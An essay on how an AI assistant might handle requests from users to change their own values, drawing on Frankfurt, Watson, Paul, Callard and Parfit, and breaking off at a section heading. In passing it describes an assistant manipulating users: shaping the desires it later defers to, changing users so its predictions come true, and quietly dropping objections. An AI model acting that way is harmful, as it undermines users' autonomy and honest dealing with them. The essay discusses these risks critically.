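# How an AI assistant should respond when a user asks for help changing their own values

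## What a person asks for when they ask to change their values

Most requests to an AI assistant take the user's wants as given. Someone wants a cheaper flight or a clearer letter, and the assistant helps them get it. In a smaller group of requests, people ask for help changing the wants themselves. They may want to enjoy exercise, care less about status, take up a faith, or stop longing for something out of reach. How an assistant should respond is a question for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. It is also a version of an older question in philosophy about what it means to want different wants.

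For example, a man runs three mornings a week on his doctor's advice and dislikes it. He writes to an assistant that he wants to become someone who enjoys running and does not need another training plan.

A friend would know roughly how to help this man, but an assistant whose task is to satisfy his preferences has a harder time. On any given morning he prefers staying in bed to running, so an assistant serving that preference would help him stay in bed, the reverse of what he asked. It could aim instead to satisfy the preferences he will have afterwards. If he comes to love running, his mornings will suit him well. But they would suit him just as well if the assistant soothed his worries about his health until he could sleep in without guilt, which he didn't ask for.

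An obvious answer is that the man also has a preference about his preferences, and that the assistant should serve that one. Whether this is right depends largely on whether such a preference should override his others, but the terms need clarifying first.

### Preferences, values and character

The principal is the person an assistant acts for and whose instructions it gives weight to, which in every case here is the user. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) states and then rejects the usual view that an assistant with a single principal should maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences.

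A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another at a given time, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy writes as "Agent A prefers X to Y". A value is something a person treats as important across many situations and uses to judge their options and themselves. The philosopher Gary Watson, in *Free Agency* (1975), tied a person's values to what they would describe, when calm and not deceiving themselves, as "definitive of the good, fulfilling, and defensible life". He admitted that few people have fully worked this out, but he thought everyone has some long-term aims and principles that they are willing to defend.

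Character is broader still. Badhwar's *Moral Character* (2013) defines it by the traits, good and bad, that make a person who she is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* adds that philosophers usually take such traits to be stable dispositions, such as an honest person's disposition to tell the truth. A person's character can conflict with their values. For example, someone may decide that chasing status is shallow but still wince for years whenever a rival is promoted. A request for help changing either one counts here as a request for value change.

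Alignment researchers often use values, goals and preferences interchangeably as targets, according to the review *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025). *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) gives the example of InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model. Annotators considered whether its answers were helpful, honest and harmless, and the developers combined their feedback into a single reward signal. That signal doesn't show whether a rating came from a moral conviction or a passing taste. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that preferences come in layers, some momentary and some long-standing, and that a system aligned to a snapshot of them may misrepresent the commitments that last.

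Some requests resemble requests to change values but raise fewer problems. The runner could have asked for help getting out of the door, which concerns his behaviour, whether running wrecks the knees, which concerns his beliefs, or how to pace himself, which concerns his skill. Help with any of these might make running more pleasant. But if he ran every day for a year, with good form and sound knees, and still hated it, he could fairly complain that he had not got what he asked for.

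A request for help changing behaviour is easy to mistake for a request for help changing values. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who for health reasons tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and who later asks it to order fast food. Her first request is meant to restrict what she does, without asking the assistant to change her taste for fast food.

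Beliefs need more care, because a good deal of what looks like disagreement about values is disagreement about facts. Working notes by Brewer make this point and separate out a further case, conceptual clarification, in which someone cares about a thing and then learns that they were confused about what it covers. What remains runs from new tastes, such as coming to like jazz, down to changes at a basic level. The difference has a practical side for an AI system. When a preference shifts because the person has learned something, the system can aim at what they would prefer if they knew more. When a value shifts through drift, choice or some transforming experience, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue, the later preferences are in no sense more informed than the earlier ones, so this method runs out. (Skill is messier. People do practise an art in order to appreciate it, and then the lesson is the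 means and the new value is the point.)

### Wanting to want

The standard vocabulary for such requests comes from Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do or not to do something. A second-order desire is a desire about which desires to have or act on. Frankfurt thought that many animals have first-order desires but that only humans seem to form second-order ones, because only humans can look at their own motives and want them to be different.

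A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt's example is a physician who treats drug addicts and believes he would help them better if he knew what the craving was like. He wants to want the drug but does not want to take it, and he might sensibly make sure he could not get any. More often, though, people want a certain desire to be the one that leads them to act. Frankfurt called this a second-order volition and considered it essential to being a person. He used the word "wanton" for a creature that has no second-order volitions and does not care which of its desires it acts on.

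Frankfurt held that anyone with a second-order volition must already have the desire in question, at some strength. That may be true of a man who wants his desire to concentrate on his work to prevail over his other desires. But the claim seems too strong for some requests to change values. An unbeliever can want devotion to move her before she feels any, and Frankfurt conceded in a footnote that there may be exceptions. The distinction is still useful to a helper, because strengthening a desire that keeps losing to others is a different task from creating one that doesn't yet exist.

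Frankfurt's best-known illustration concerns addicts with the same physical craving. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he sides with the desire to refrain. He fights the craving but loses every time. Because he has taken sides, he can say without contradiction that the force moving him to take the drug is not his own. The second addict, a wanton, does not care which of his desires he acts on. Frankfurt later adds a third, the willing addict, who is delighted with his condition and would do what he could to revive the craving if it began to fade.

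Suppose the unwilling addict and the willing one both write to an assistant. The unwilling addict asks for help losing his craving, and the willing addict, who has noticed his craving weaken, asks for help getting it back. Both requests come from second-order volitions, and on Frankfurt's account neither outranks the other. Frankfurt wrote that second-order volitions need not express a moral stance and that a person may form them capriciously, with no serious thought about what is at stake. So a helper can use the hierarchy to identify which desire the person has made his own, but not to judge whether that desire is good.

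Frankfurt's later lectures, *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right* (2005), explain why people need help at all. He held that caring about something means wanting it and wanting to keep wanting it, so a person who cares will try to refresh the desire when it weakens. But what people care about is not always up to them, and nobody can start or stop loving something by an act of will alone. "Our volitional character does not change just because we wish it to change," he said. At most, people can arrange conditions that make a new love more likely, and sometimes they can't do even that.

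A rule that AI systems should find a user's higher-order desire and side with it calls for caution, because an assistant in daily conversation with someone could help form the desires it then defers to. *Recommended Selves* (2026), which applies Frankfurt's ideas to algorithmic filtering, comes close to supplying the premise for such a rule. It sets out a view on which second-order desires constitute the person someone really is, even when those desires fail to direct what the person does. But the paper also observes that nobody is born with second-order desires and that people go on defining them throughout their lives.

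### Watson's objection

Watson asked why the higher-order desire should take priority. Second-order volitions, he pointed out, are themselves only desires. The runner wants to stay in bed, wants to run, and wants to want to run. The last of these is one more competing desire, and being higher-order doesn't make it more truly his. He might not even care whether it prevails, in which case he would be a wanton about his second-order desires. If it needs the support of a third-order desire, the same doubt arises about the third, and so on without end.

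Frankfurt anticipated the regress. He wrote in 1971 that when someone identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question to ask. Watson found this answer either lame or self-defeating. If decisiveness just means refusing to climb any higher, stopping is arbitrary. If an act of commitment is what identifies a person with a desire, the orders of desire don't do so, and the person might as well commit directly to a course of action.

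Watson himself distinguished wanting from valuing. To value something is to judge it good, but a person can want something regardless of what they judge good. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet without seeing any good in it. Watson thought people mostly start by asking what is worth doing, and that their wishes about their own desires follow from the answer. He also warned that upbringing can leave attitudes that pass for values. A man who grew up thinking divorce wicked may feel guilty at the thought of it while seeing no justification at all for staying married. On Watson's account, that guilt is not a value because, like hunger, it does not depend on what he judges good.

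Frankfurt replied more than once, and *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters, 2016) traces the replies. In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1988), Frankfurt admitted that his talk of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure" and explained it by comparison with arithmetic. Someone who has checked a sum can stop without being arbitrary if they see no conflict between the results and no reason to expect one. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare add that the person can stop without being sure that no conflict will ever turn up, as long as they decide that more checking is not worth it. In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), Frankfurt moved from decision to satisfaction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* describe as an absence of "restlessness or resistance" towards one's motives.

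Neither reply quite restores the casting vote. Adrian Piper objected to the original version on the grounds that people cannot simply decide whether questions remain, because an unresolved matter keeps raising them however firmly they have closed it. The objection also applies to the comparison with arithmetic. Further checking can confirm the right answer to a sum, but it is unclear what it would confirm when the question is whether to love running. Peeters thinks satisfaction is too weak a criterion, and the problem is easy to see when an assistant is involved, since a person may be satisfied because they are weary or because a machine persuaded them. An assistant that took the user's contentment with a new desire as proof that the change was right would be judging its own help by a feeling it may have produced.

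A request to change one's values is usually good evidence of what a person judges worthwhile, but poor evidence when the wish comes from pressure or a bad week. Watson noticed that people cannot step back from all their values at once, and that they reject some ends only on the basis of others they keep. Frankfurt argued similarly in his lectures that a person who suspended every conviction could not begin to ask what to care about. So each request presumably rests on a value the person is not asking to change, and a helper can ask what it is.

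### Six cases

The answer may come easily or not at all. Six invented cases give some of the range.

- A runner exercises for his health, dislikes it, and wants to enjoy it.
- A lawyer wants to care less about status and more about teaching.
- An unbeliever wants to share her spouse's faith. Going along to services would not be enough for her.
- A woman whose family bars her from working wants to stop wanting a career.
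- A man wants to be rid of his attraction to men.
- A manager feels guilty about hurting people and wants the guilt to stop.

In Frankfurt's terms, the six requests look alike because each person has a second-order desire to gain or lose some desire or feeling. But few people would answer all six the same way, so the reasons for treating them differently must come from something other than this shared structure.

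The runner already values his health and wants to enjoy running too. The lawyer is asking for a deeper change, because status is one of the standards by which she now judges lives, including her own. The unbeliever's request involves beliefs as well as values, and beliefs can be judged against evidence in a way that enjoyment cannot. The woman's request raises doubt about where her wish came from, since it may be what philosophers call an adaptive preference, one shaped by a person's limited options. If the assistant succeeds, she may suffer less, but the ban will remain.

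Watson's essay describes a case similar to the fifth, a man who thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil and sees no reason at all to act on them. Watson contrasted him with a celibate who sees some value in sex but more in abstinence. The two could send an assistant the same message, and it wouldn't show whether the first man's horror was a considered judgement or a leftover of his upbringing. Peeters also reports a warning from the philosopher David Velleman, who went back to the case of Freud's patient the Rat Man. The patient both loved and hated his father but acknowledged only the love. On Velleman's reading, the effort to disown the hatred made him ill.

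The manager's case differs from the rest because the change could harm other people. The manager's guilt may be like the guilt about divorce, a reflex that no longer matches anything the manager believes, or it may be the main thing keeping the manager from hurting people more.

### Deferring, questioning and resisting

An assistant can respond to any of these requests in roughly three ways. It can defer by helping as asked, question the request before or while helping, or resist by declining or steering the person away from the change. If the lawyer asked for help, a deferring assistant would start helping her care less about status and make more time for teaching. A questioning one might ask what she expects to get from teaching, perhaps while looking for a class she could teach. A resisting one would refuse, or keep returning to how well her career is going. These categories overlap, since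 an assistant that keeps asking questions and never helps is in effect resisting.

An assistant that assumes a user's preferences are fixed has to score responses to this request by a single set of preferences, but the request involves two, the set the user has now and the set they want to have. The change can look like a loss by the current set and a gain by the requested one, and the assumption of fixed preferences gives the assistant no reason to choose one set over the other.

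## Choosing values one has not yet lived with

An assistant with no way to choose between a user's present preferences and the requested ones could let the user choose. The lawyer can presumably say whether she would rather build her life around status or teaching, but she has lived only one of those lives, so her opinion of the other is partly a guess. L. A. Paul, a philosopher at Yale, argues that people can only guess in some of life's biggest choices, and that the usual way of choosing rationally then fails.

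In *Becoming a Vampire*, the first chapter of *Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) asks the reader to imagine having a single chance to become a vampire. The bite is quick and painless, and its effects are permanent. Modern vampires drink only animal blood. All the reader's friends have already become vampires and love their new lives, but they say that no human could understand why. The reader can't find out what being a vampire is like without becoming one, and the friends' advice is hard to use because they now have the preferences of vampires.

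### Paul's argument

The procedure Paul has in mind is expected utility theory, used as a method for making decisions. For each option, a person lists the possible outcomes, gives each a value and a probability, multiplies the two and adds up the results. They then choose the option with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of a $100 bet on a football team with an even chance of winning, where a win pays $105. The bet's expected value is 0.5 × 105 − 0.5 × 100 = 2.5, or $2.50, while the expected value of declining is zero. A more cautious person might compare only the worst outcomes and keep the money. Both methods require knowing what the outcomes are worth.

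Paul's first premise is that a rational choice needs such values, and her second is that people can learn some of them only by living through the outcome. In a talk from the same year, Paul illustrated this with durian, a Southeast Asian fruit she had never tasted. Some people compare it to eating vanilla ice cream beside a sewer, and others call it the king of fruits. Someone who has never tried it can't choose between durian and pineapple based on taste, however many descriptions they read. Paul calls the first bite an epistemic transformation because it teaches the person something that only the experience could teach. She draws on Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, who grows up in a black-and-white room, reads everything about colour, and still learns something when she first sees a red fire engine.

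The third premise is that some experiences also change the person having them. A personal transformation changes someone's core preferences or their sense of what kind of person they are. Tasting durian doesn't do this. In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, Paul (2019) reserves the term "transformative experience" for experiences that both teach people what something is like and transform them personally. She thinks the two are linked, because people who learn what something is like discover more about it, which can change what they care about.

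Parenthood is Paul's main real-life example. Much of what being a parent is like comes from the attachment to a particular child, and nobody can form that attachment or know what it will be like before the child exists. Parents also tend to end up with different priorities from the ones they had when they decided. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) concluded that people who decide by picturing what having a child would be like for them do not choose rationally, whether they choose to have a child or stay childless. Her argument therefore doesn't support staying as one is, and an assistant would need some other reason to treat a user's present values as the safe default.

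The two kinds of transformation cause separate problems. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Transformative Experience* calls the first "the argument from radical ignorance" because it arises from not knowing what the new life is like. Even if the unbeliever knew exactly what it would be like to have her spouse's faith, she would still have to decide whether to judge that life by her present values or by the ones she would then hold. More information about the experience wouldn't settle how to weigh the two.

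The six cases differ a good deal on both counts. The runner has run for months and has enjoyed other things, so he can imagine fairly well what enjoying a run would be like. The lawyer could teach an evening class and learn something within weeks. The unbeliever's case is much closer to the vampire case, because she would adopt a view of the whole world, and the people who can describe it to her already hold it.

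### Can people find out in advance?

Some philosophers reject the first premise. On a view common in economics, preferences come first and utilities only describe them, so a person chooses rationally as long as their preferences are consistent. *Transformative Experience* (Villiger, 2024), a survey of the debate, also describes theories that judge a choice by whether it maximises expected utility, regardless of how the person reached it. By that standard, someone who resolves to try for a baby if it rains on their next birthday may have chosen well. *Religious Experience, Voluntarist Reasons, and the Transformative Experience Puzzle* (Chan, 2016) notes another reply, that decision procedures exist to handle uncertainty and can handle this kind too. These may be good defences of decision theory, but they don't help the unbeliever much, because she wants to know how to make up her mind.

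The second premise has drawn more criticism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harman argues that people who have cared for a much younger sibling, or watched a close friend become a parent, have some evidence of what parenthood is like. Krishnamurthy makes a similar argument about babysitting and raising a cat. Sharadin argues from ordinary features of parenthood, such as lost sleep and lack of money, that many philosophy graduate students already know well. Kind thinks that someone with a good enough imagination could start from babysitting and gradually work up to imagining what having a child is like.

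Paul answered Harman that if looking after a sibling really taught her what parenthood is like, then her transformative experience came earlier, with the sibling. This answer is consistent, but it limits Paul's argument to people whose past contains nothing close enough to the new experience, and it is hard to tell who they are. The argument is strongest for new senses, because a person blind from birth probably has no experience from which to work out what sight is like.

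In a 2022 meta-analysis cited in Villiger's survey, Mathony and Messerli found that people predicted their feelings about transformative outcomes no less accurately than their feelings about familiar ones. Paul could answer that predicting how happy one will be is different from knowing what one will be happy about, and that the experience has changed the person who later confirms the forecast. Both points seem fair, but the finding is still evidence against any general claim that people are unusually bad at predicting how they will feel after such changes.

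Sometimes a person can know an outcome's value without knowing what it will be like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience that they can't describe, so it seems reasonable to look. McKinnon's more serious example is gender transition. Many trans people are severely depressed and at risk of suicide before they transition. That alternative is so bad that the decision to transition can be rational even for someone who doesn't know what life afterwards will be like. Kauppinen goes further and argues that how an outcome feels doesn't matter at all in such choices. On this view, people should look for something objectively valuable that builds on their past efforts and fits their commitments.

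Bykvist accused Paul of "texture fetishism", or caring too much about how a life feels from the inside. Paul (2019), in *Reply to Symposiasts*, answered that these choices involve serious losses. A man blind from birth who gains sight will probably get around less well than before, because the skills he has spent a lifetime building don't carry over, and his relationships will change too. Even if he hears on good authority that he will be happier on balance, he would still want to know what he was getting in exchange for what he gave up.

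### Relying on other people's experience

Paul thinks people should consult testimony and research and then weigh what they learn for themselves, but that this takes them only so far. One of her reasons is that telling the blind man that green will be his favourite colour doesn't teach him what green looks like. Another is that an average may not apply to the person asking. In an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy bases on work by Moss, half of all people who give birth describe it as miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who may decline one can't simply take her own chance to be 50 per cent. With religious conversion, nobody may know which traits distinguish converts who are glad from those who regret it, so the unbeliever can't tell which group she would be in. Better data would reduce this problem, though probably not remove it.

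Paul's deeper objection is that relying on numbers can cut people off from their own decisions. In her 2014 talk, she described a woman who has no children, wants none and loves her life. All the research indicates, and everyone she knows agrees, that she would be far happier as a parent. If she aims to maximise her utility, she should have a child, which means overruling the person she is now for the sake of someone she doesn't want to become. Paul calls this a kind of self-alienation. Many people share the intuition behind it. Oktar and Lombrozo (2022) asked people to choose between a partner who was the better match on paper and one they got on with better for reasons they couldn't explain. Most favoured the second and saw the choice as involving authenticity. These results show how people like to make such choices, but not whether they choose well.

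Paul's example of the lobotomy raises the same worry. People seem content after a frontal lobotomy, she writes, and nobody takes this as a reason to have one. If an experience makes people glad they had it, their gladness is not independent evidence that they chose well. This general point seems right, although the example is a little unfair to parents and converts, since a lobotomy damages the faculties a person would use to judge it.

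Several philosophers treat testimony as evidence about the chooser's own utilities, which seems sensible. A patient who hears that a drug makes most people drowsy learns something about how she will probably feel, and she doesn't betray herself by acting on it. Paul's charge of alienation applies with full force only when the statistics replace a person's own judgement altogether.

Paul's own solution is for people to ask whether they want to discover who they would become, since they can't compare what the two lives would be like. They can choose the discovery, whether it turns out good or bad, or choose to keep their present self. Paul uses this to defend people who decline parenthood against the charge that they don't know what is good for them. They may accept that they would be happier as parents and still prefer to remain who they are.

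Few philosophers have taken up this proposal. Villiger's survey reports three main objections. First, Paul holds that the unknown feel of an outcome might outweigh everything a person knows about it, but she gives no reason why it couldn't also outweigh the value of discovery. Second, it is unclear what kind of value discovery has. If it lies in the experience, the person can't know it beforehand, and if it lies elsewhere, it is one more of the known values that Paul considers insufficient. Third, discovery doesn't help anyone choose between two transformative options, since both offer it. Others object that curiosity about parenthood is a poor reason to have a child, who will have interests of their own.

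Requested value change raises a simpler difficulty, because the unbeliever wants a particular discovery. She would also find out who she could become by joining the army or taking up a different religion, but she asked for neither.

### Whether AI could fill the gap

A person may lack the information to value a new life. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) concludes that, for transformative choices, an AI system would not change this, even by drawing on the recorded experience of millions of people and everything the person has ever written. The paper assumes that AI systems are free of bias and draw the right conclusions from any data that exist, and that users are already rational and can judge roughly how accurate those conclusions are. Because these assumptions are generous, the negative result doesn't depend on present models being weak.

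In what Villiger calls easy choices, a person could in principle rank the options without help. AI makes the ranking faster and more accurate, as a weather app does for someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. Drawing on Sharadin, Villiger warns that a system can also improve its predictions by changing the user. If a film service keeps suggesting the same sort of film, the viewer may come to like it through exposure alone, making the prediction true.

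In a hard choice, neither option is better, but the two aren't equal either. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls such options "on a par". Villiger's example is choosing between medicine, which stands for helping people, and philosophy, which stands for pursuing truth. Chang thinks a person can drift into one option or commit to it, and that committing creates a new reason in its favour. A drifter can use an AI system as a coin toss. Someone who wants to commit can talk the choice through with a chatbot, and may find a reason in its replies that they recognise and adopt. Just obeying the chatbot wouldn't count as committing, because the reason has to become the person's own.

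The lawyer's choice between status and teaching could be of this kind. An assistant could easily miss this, because someone who has committed to tennis over an equally good sport behaves exactly like someone who always preferred tennis. Villiger suggests that developers could program systems to flag likely cases, such as those where two values differ in kind and neither dominates the other.

The data needed to predict the value of a transformative choice, such as becoming a parent, don't exist. A court can use AI to predict whether a prisoner will reoffend because past records show who did. To predict the value of parenthood, a system would need records of how much value parents got from it, and utilities don't transfer from one person to another. They are measured on an interval scale, like temperature, so the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary. If a parent's utility for having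 a child is u, then on another person's scale it is a × u + b, and nobody knows a or b. Finding them takes two fixed points that both scales share, just as the freezing and boiling points of water let us convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. Villiger thinks no such fixed points exist for utilities.

Researchers could instead ask people to rate how much they liked an outcome from one to seven. But the steps between ratings may be unequal, and people may understand the words differently. Liking is also only part of what makes an outcome valuable. A system also can't skip values and infer preferences from behaviour, as recommender systems do. People facing a transformative choice don't know which option is best for them, so their choices don't reveal it.

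### Preference predictors and digital twins

Villiger then sets the data problem aside and considers a tool from medical ethics. A patient preference predictor estimates what an unconscious patient would choose from the choices of similar people. Earp and colleagues (2024) proposed a personalised version that would also use the patient's emails, blog posts and social media. If such a tool uses someone's own words, the values it identifies might be the person's own, and following it wouldn't alienate them from their choice. The bioethicist Schwan has suggested that it might even help justify overruling patients who can speak for themselves, when their decision goes against their deeper commitments.

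Villiger rejects this with a dilemma. Suppose the predictor has data showing that a woman watches a lot of baby videos. It can predict her values from this only by adding a generalisation, such as that people who watch more baby videos value parenthood more. If the generalisation comes from other people, the predictor has only used her data to place her in a narrower group, and the values it predicts are the group's. If the generalisation comes from her own past, for example that she has always got more out of options she wrote about warmly, the values are hers but concern other things, because she has never been a parent. Villiger doubts that warm words about parenthood could predict a value that is hidden from the person writing them.

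Even an accurate prediction would not acquaint her with the person she might become. A digital twin is supposed to help: developers would train a language model on her data, simulate the changes that parenthood would bring, and let her talk to the result. Villiger replies that accurate twins are far from feasible, especially since parenthood depends on the particular child. The twin would also be imitating a parent without ever having raised a child, and Villiger sees no reason why talking to it should work better than talking to an actual parent who used to be like her. The makers of Future You, a platform where people explore possible futures in conversation, stress that it does not accurately predict anyone's future self.

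Several of these steps depend on disputable assumptions. Villiger takes from Paul both the method of choosing and the claim that people can't know the value of a new experience in advance. Anyone persuaded by Harman or Kind will think that people start with a rough estimate, which an AI system could improve. The claim about utility scales is disputable too, since people compare their lives with other people's and seem to learn from it, however roughly.

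The first half of the dilemma looks weaker than Villiger makes it, because a prediction about one person can rest on data from others. A pharmacist predicts from trials on strangers that a pill will ease someone's headache, and the relief is still that person's own. Villiger partly allows for this, granting for argument's sake that accuracy may be all that matters, but then returns to the problem of the changed self. The second half depends on a question that someone could test. Most adults have been through many firsts, such as leaving home, living abroad or losing a parent, and researchers could measure whether what they wrote beforehand predicted how those turned out. Villiger answers the question with an argument alone, but a value hidden from introspection may still correlate with something else.

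The claim about the feasibility of twins may become outdated, but however good the simulation becomes, a twin will not have lived the life. Assuming that users are already rational leaves out much of what an assistant might do for a real person, such as correcting a false belief or pointing out a third option. Real users may also be bad at judging how accurate a fluent prediction is.

Villiger's last argument survives all of this. Suppose an AI system correctly forecast both the new life and the new values. Someone would still have to decide how much the present values should count against the future ones, and that is a normative question which no forecast answers. (A similar problem troubles theories that define what is good for people by what a fully informed version of them would advise, since some of the information comes only with experiences that change the adviser.)

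### Callard on aspiration

Paul and Villiger both picture a person who has to make a choice. The philosopher Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), doubts that people usually acquire values this way. She points out that prospective parents often spend years thinking about children and learning what they can, so the moment of decision is one step in a longer process. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she also objects to Paul's solution on the grounds that a bare wish for discovery gives no reason to value one discovery above another.

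Aspiration is the gradual work of acquiring a value that one does not yet fully grasp. Callard's example is a student who takes a music class because she wants to appreciate classical music. She can't give the reasons a music lover would give, because she doesn't yet hear what they hear. A good grade is the wrong sort of reason, since she could get one and still be bored by Brahms. Callard says the student acts on a proleptic reason, a provisional reason that points towards a good of which she has only an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp". The student may motivate herself with things she already values, such as her teacher's approval or a treat for staying awake through a symphony, but she knows these are stand-ins and hopes to stop needing them.

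Callard contrasts this with ambition. Ambitious people pursue something whose value they already understand, such as money or fame, and they can get it without learning to value anything new. A second student in the same class, for example, might only want to be able to talk about opera with clients. Both students could ask an assistant for the same playlist. The lawyer should be careful not to confuse the two motives. If she wants to teach mainly so that people will admire her for giving up a grand career, she is still pursuing status.

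A student learning to love music can't fully judge her own progress, so she relies on people who already value it. A teacher chooses what she should hear next, tells her what to listen for, and notices mistakes that she can't yet detect, though the student must do the work of changing herself. An AI assistant could do much of the teacher's part at any hour. It is less clear whether an assistant could vouch for the music as someone who loves it can, so an honest one would probably send her to concerts and to other listeners.

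This account fits ordinary life better than Paul's does, but a cult recruit can also say that he doesn't see the point yet and trusts his teacher that he will. To him, his reasons may look just like the music student's. The difference must lie elsewhere, perhaps in whether the value is a real one or whether the training leaves the person able to object and quit.

Some changes are also hard to make gradually. Years of reading about children don't produce the attachment to an actual child, and having a child can't be undone. When a change is gradual, the small steps can make its size hard to see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of love. Nobody is transformed by smiling at a new acquaintance, or by the coffee or dinner that follows, yet decades later the two people want things that neither could have imagined. If a person's values shift slightly with each step they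 approve, they never judge the whole change by the values they started with.

Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who wrote about such decisions before Paul, recommended making them less abrupt and keeping a way back, as couples do when they live together before marrying. Her advice and Callard's view together answer part of Paul's challenge. Someone can act reasonably towards a value they can't yet assess by asking whether the next step is worth taking, then asking again after it. They still can't know the value of the final outcome, and Paul's problem returns at any step that is hard to undo. Parenthood plainly involves such a step, though running or wine may not.

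### What an assistant could tell the unbeliever

Religious belief falls somewhere between. In *Transformative Experience and the Problem of Religious Disagreement*, Blanchard and Paul describe a believer who tells a sceptic that evidence of God is available only to people who open themselves to it through practice and a change of character. The sceptic is happy to read arguments for God's existence, but he refuses the practice. He fears that it would turn him into someone whose judgement he would not now trust, and that only this person would find the evidence convincing. Blanchard and Paul think his refusal can be reasonable, and that a believer could refuse the sceptic's way of life on the same grounds. *The Paradox of Empathy* (Paul 2021) describes the general problem that a commitment to truth requires an open mind, but opening one's mind may expose it to corruption.

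Unlike this sceptic, the unbeliever wants the change, but she shares his predicament. Blanchard and Paul take up a point that Daniel Garber made about Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to live as if God exists. If God exists, religious practice may reveal this to her. But it may also make her believe if God does not exist, and afterwards she couldn't tell from the inside which had happened. If she converts without learning any new facts, only seeing the old ones differently, she will have no neutral position from which to judge whether the change was an improvement. Her former self will be like a friend who is equally well informed and disagrees with her.

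An assistant could explain what her spouse's religion teaches and what its members do, and set out the main arguments for and against God's existence. It could tell her that conversions are usually gradual, and describe what converts report, including those who later left. It could warn her that practicing a religion can lead people to believe it whether or not it is true. It could also help her see which steps are easy to reverse, such as attending a study group, and which are harder, such as promising to raise children in the faith.

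The assistant could also ask what she hopes to gain. She seems to want the faith itself, with love for her spouse as the more immediate reason to start. In Callard's terms, that is a respectable way to begin. If she instead wants a quieter household, she already understands its value, and there may be ways to get it that don't require faith.

The assistant could not honestly tell her what having faith would be like for her, or promise that she would be glad. If good data existed, it might estimate how satisfied converts with her background tend to be, but it should tell her that the estimate describes a group. It shouldn't tell her that her messages show she already believes deep down. If she asked for a letter from her future, faithful self, the assistant could write one as fiction, drawing on other converts' stories and her own turns of phrase. The letter could move her deeply, but it would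 not be evidence of what her life with faith would be like.

It is harder to decide whether the assistant should keep showing the unbeliever the case against belief once she has started practicing. Schwenkler (2020), in *Risking Belief*, considers the idea that people have a reason to avoid an argument if they expect it to lead them to false conclusions, and notes that most philosophers would call this closed-minded. The unbeliever might reasonably want some months of practice without a running debate, much as the music student doesn't want to hear during every symphony that the tradition is overrated. But that should be her decision, and an assistant that quietly dropped the objections because they slowed her progress would be making it for her.

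## When the earlier and the later self disagree

If the lawyer leaves her firm and comes to love teaching, she may look back on her old priorities with pity. But if she could see that future now, she might think she had settled for too little. Anyone who helps her change has to decide which of these two opinions counts.

The best-known case of such a disagreement comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that ideals fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard the man who asks as a corrupted later self and not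 as him. In middle age he does lose his ideals, and he asks her to revoke the document.

Normally the person who received a promise can waive it. Parfit compares this to a general who orders an attack at dawn, tells his troops to ignore any later order, and then orders a retreat. The troops should retreat. If the husband is thinking clearly, his wife can refuse to be released only if she believes that he is, in some sense, not the man she promised. Parfit's theory of personal identity allows for this belief. He thinks that what matters is psychological connectedness, the overlap of memories, beliefs and character between one time and another. This overlap comes in degrees, and when it is weak enough, it makes sense to speak of an earlier and a later self.

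Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replies that the theory also works against the young man. If one self's promises can't bind another, he had no right to give away land that his later self would inherit. About twenty years have passed for the wife too, so she may be a new self who never promised anything. The husband has also kept many of his memories and projects, so he presumably keeps some of his power to release her from the promise.

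Beck's objection shows that dividing a person into two selves can't settle whose decision it is, though it doesn't show that the wife is wrong to feel loyal to the young man she married. It is safer to treat the earlier and later selves as two points of view within one life, and to ask how much each should count.

### Present values, later values, or both

Parfit thought that people should give priority to the values they now accept. He borrowed an example from Thomas Nagel, in which a young man loves risk and spontaneity but expects to care about security and status in twenty years. If he gives those future values equal weight, he has to avoid anything that might embarrass his middle-aged self, such as signing a radical petition. Parfit considered it irrational for the young man to give what he now thinks contemptible the same weight as what he now thinks right.

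Parfit answered the objection that people grow wiser by saying that someone who believes a particular future view will be better justified has, in effect, already adopted it. This fits the lawyer quite well, since her present judgement may already support the change while her feelings lag behind. The unbeliever's case is harder because she can't consistently think that her spouse's faith is true and that she doesn't believe it. As she sees it now, she is asking for help believing something false, or at least unproven.

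The argument covers value judgements and ideals, but not every desire. Parfit wanted to be a poet from age seven to twenty-four, then lost the desire without deciding that poetry mattered less. The runner likewise dislikes running without judging it worthless, so he betrays no conviction by losing the dislike.

The opposite rule would count only the later values, since the later self has to live with the result. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) rejects this rule because it makes people's present values too easy to abandon. Pettigrew imagines someone in an oppressive society who can either fight the oppression or learn to value it. Under this rule, they should learn to value it if that would bring more satisfaction than a partly successful fight.

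### Weighing the lawyer's two selves

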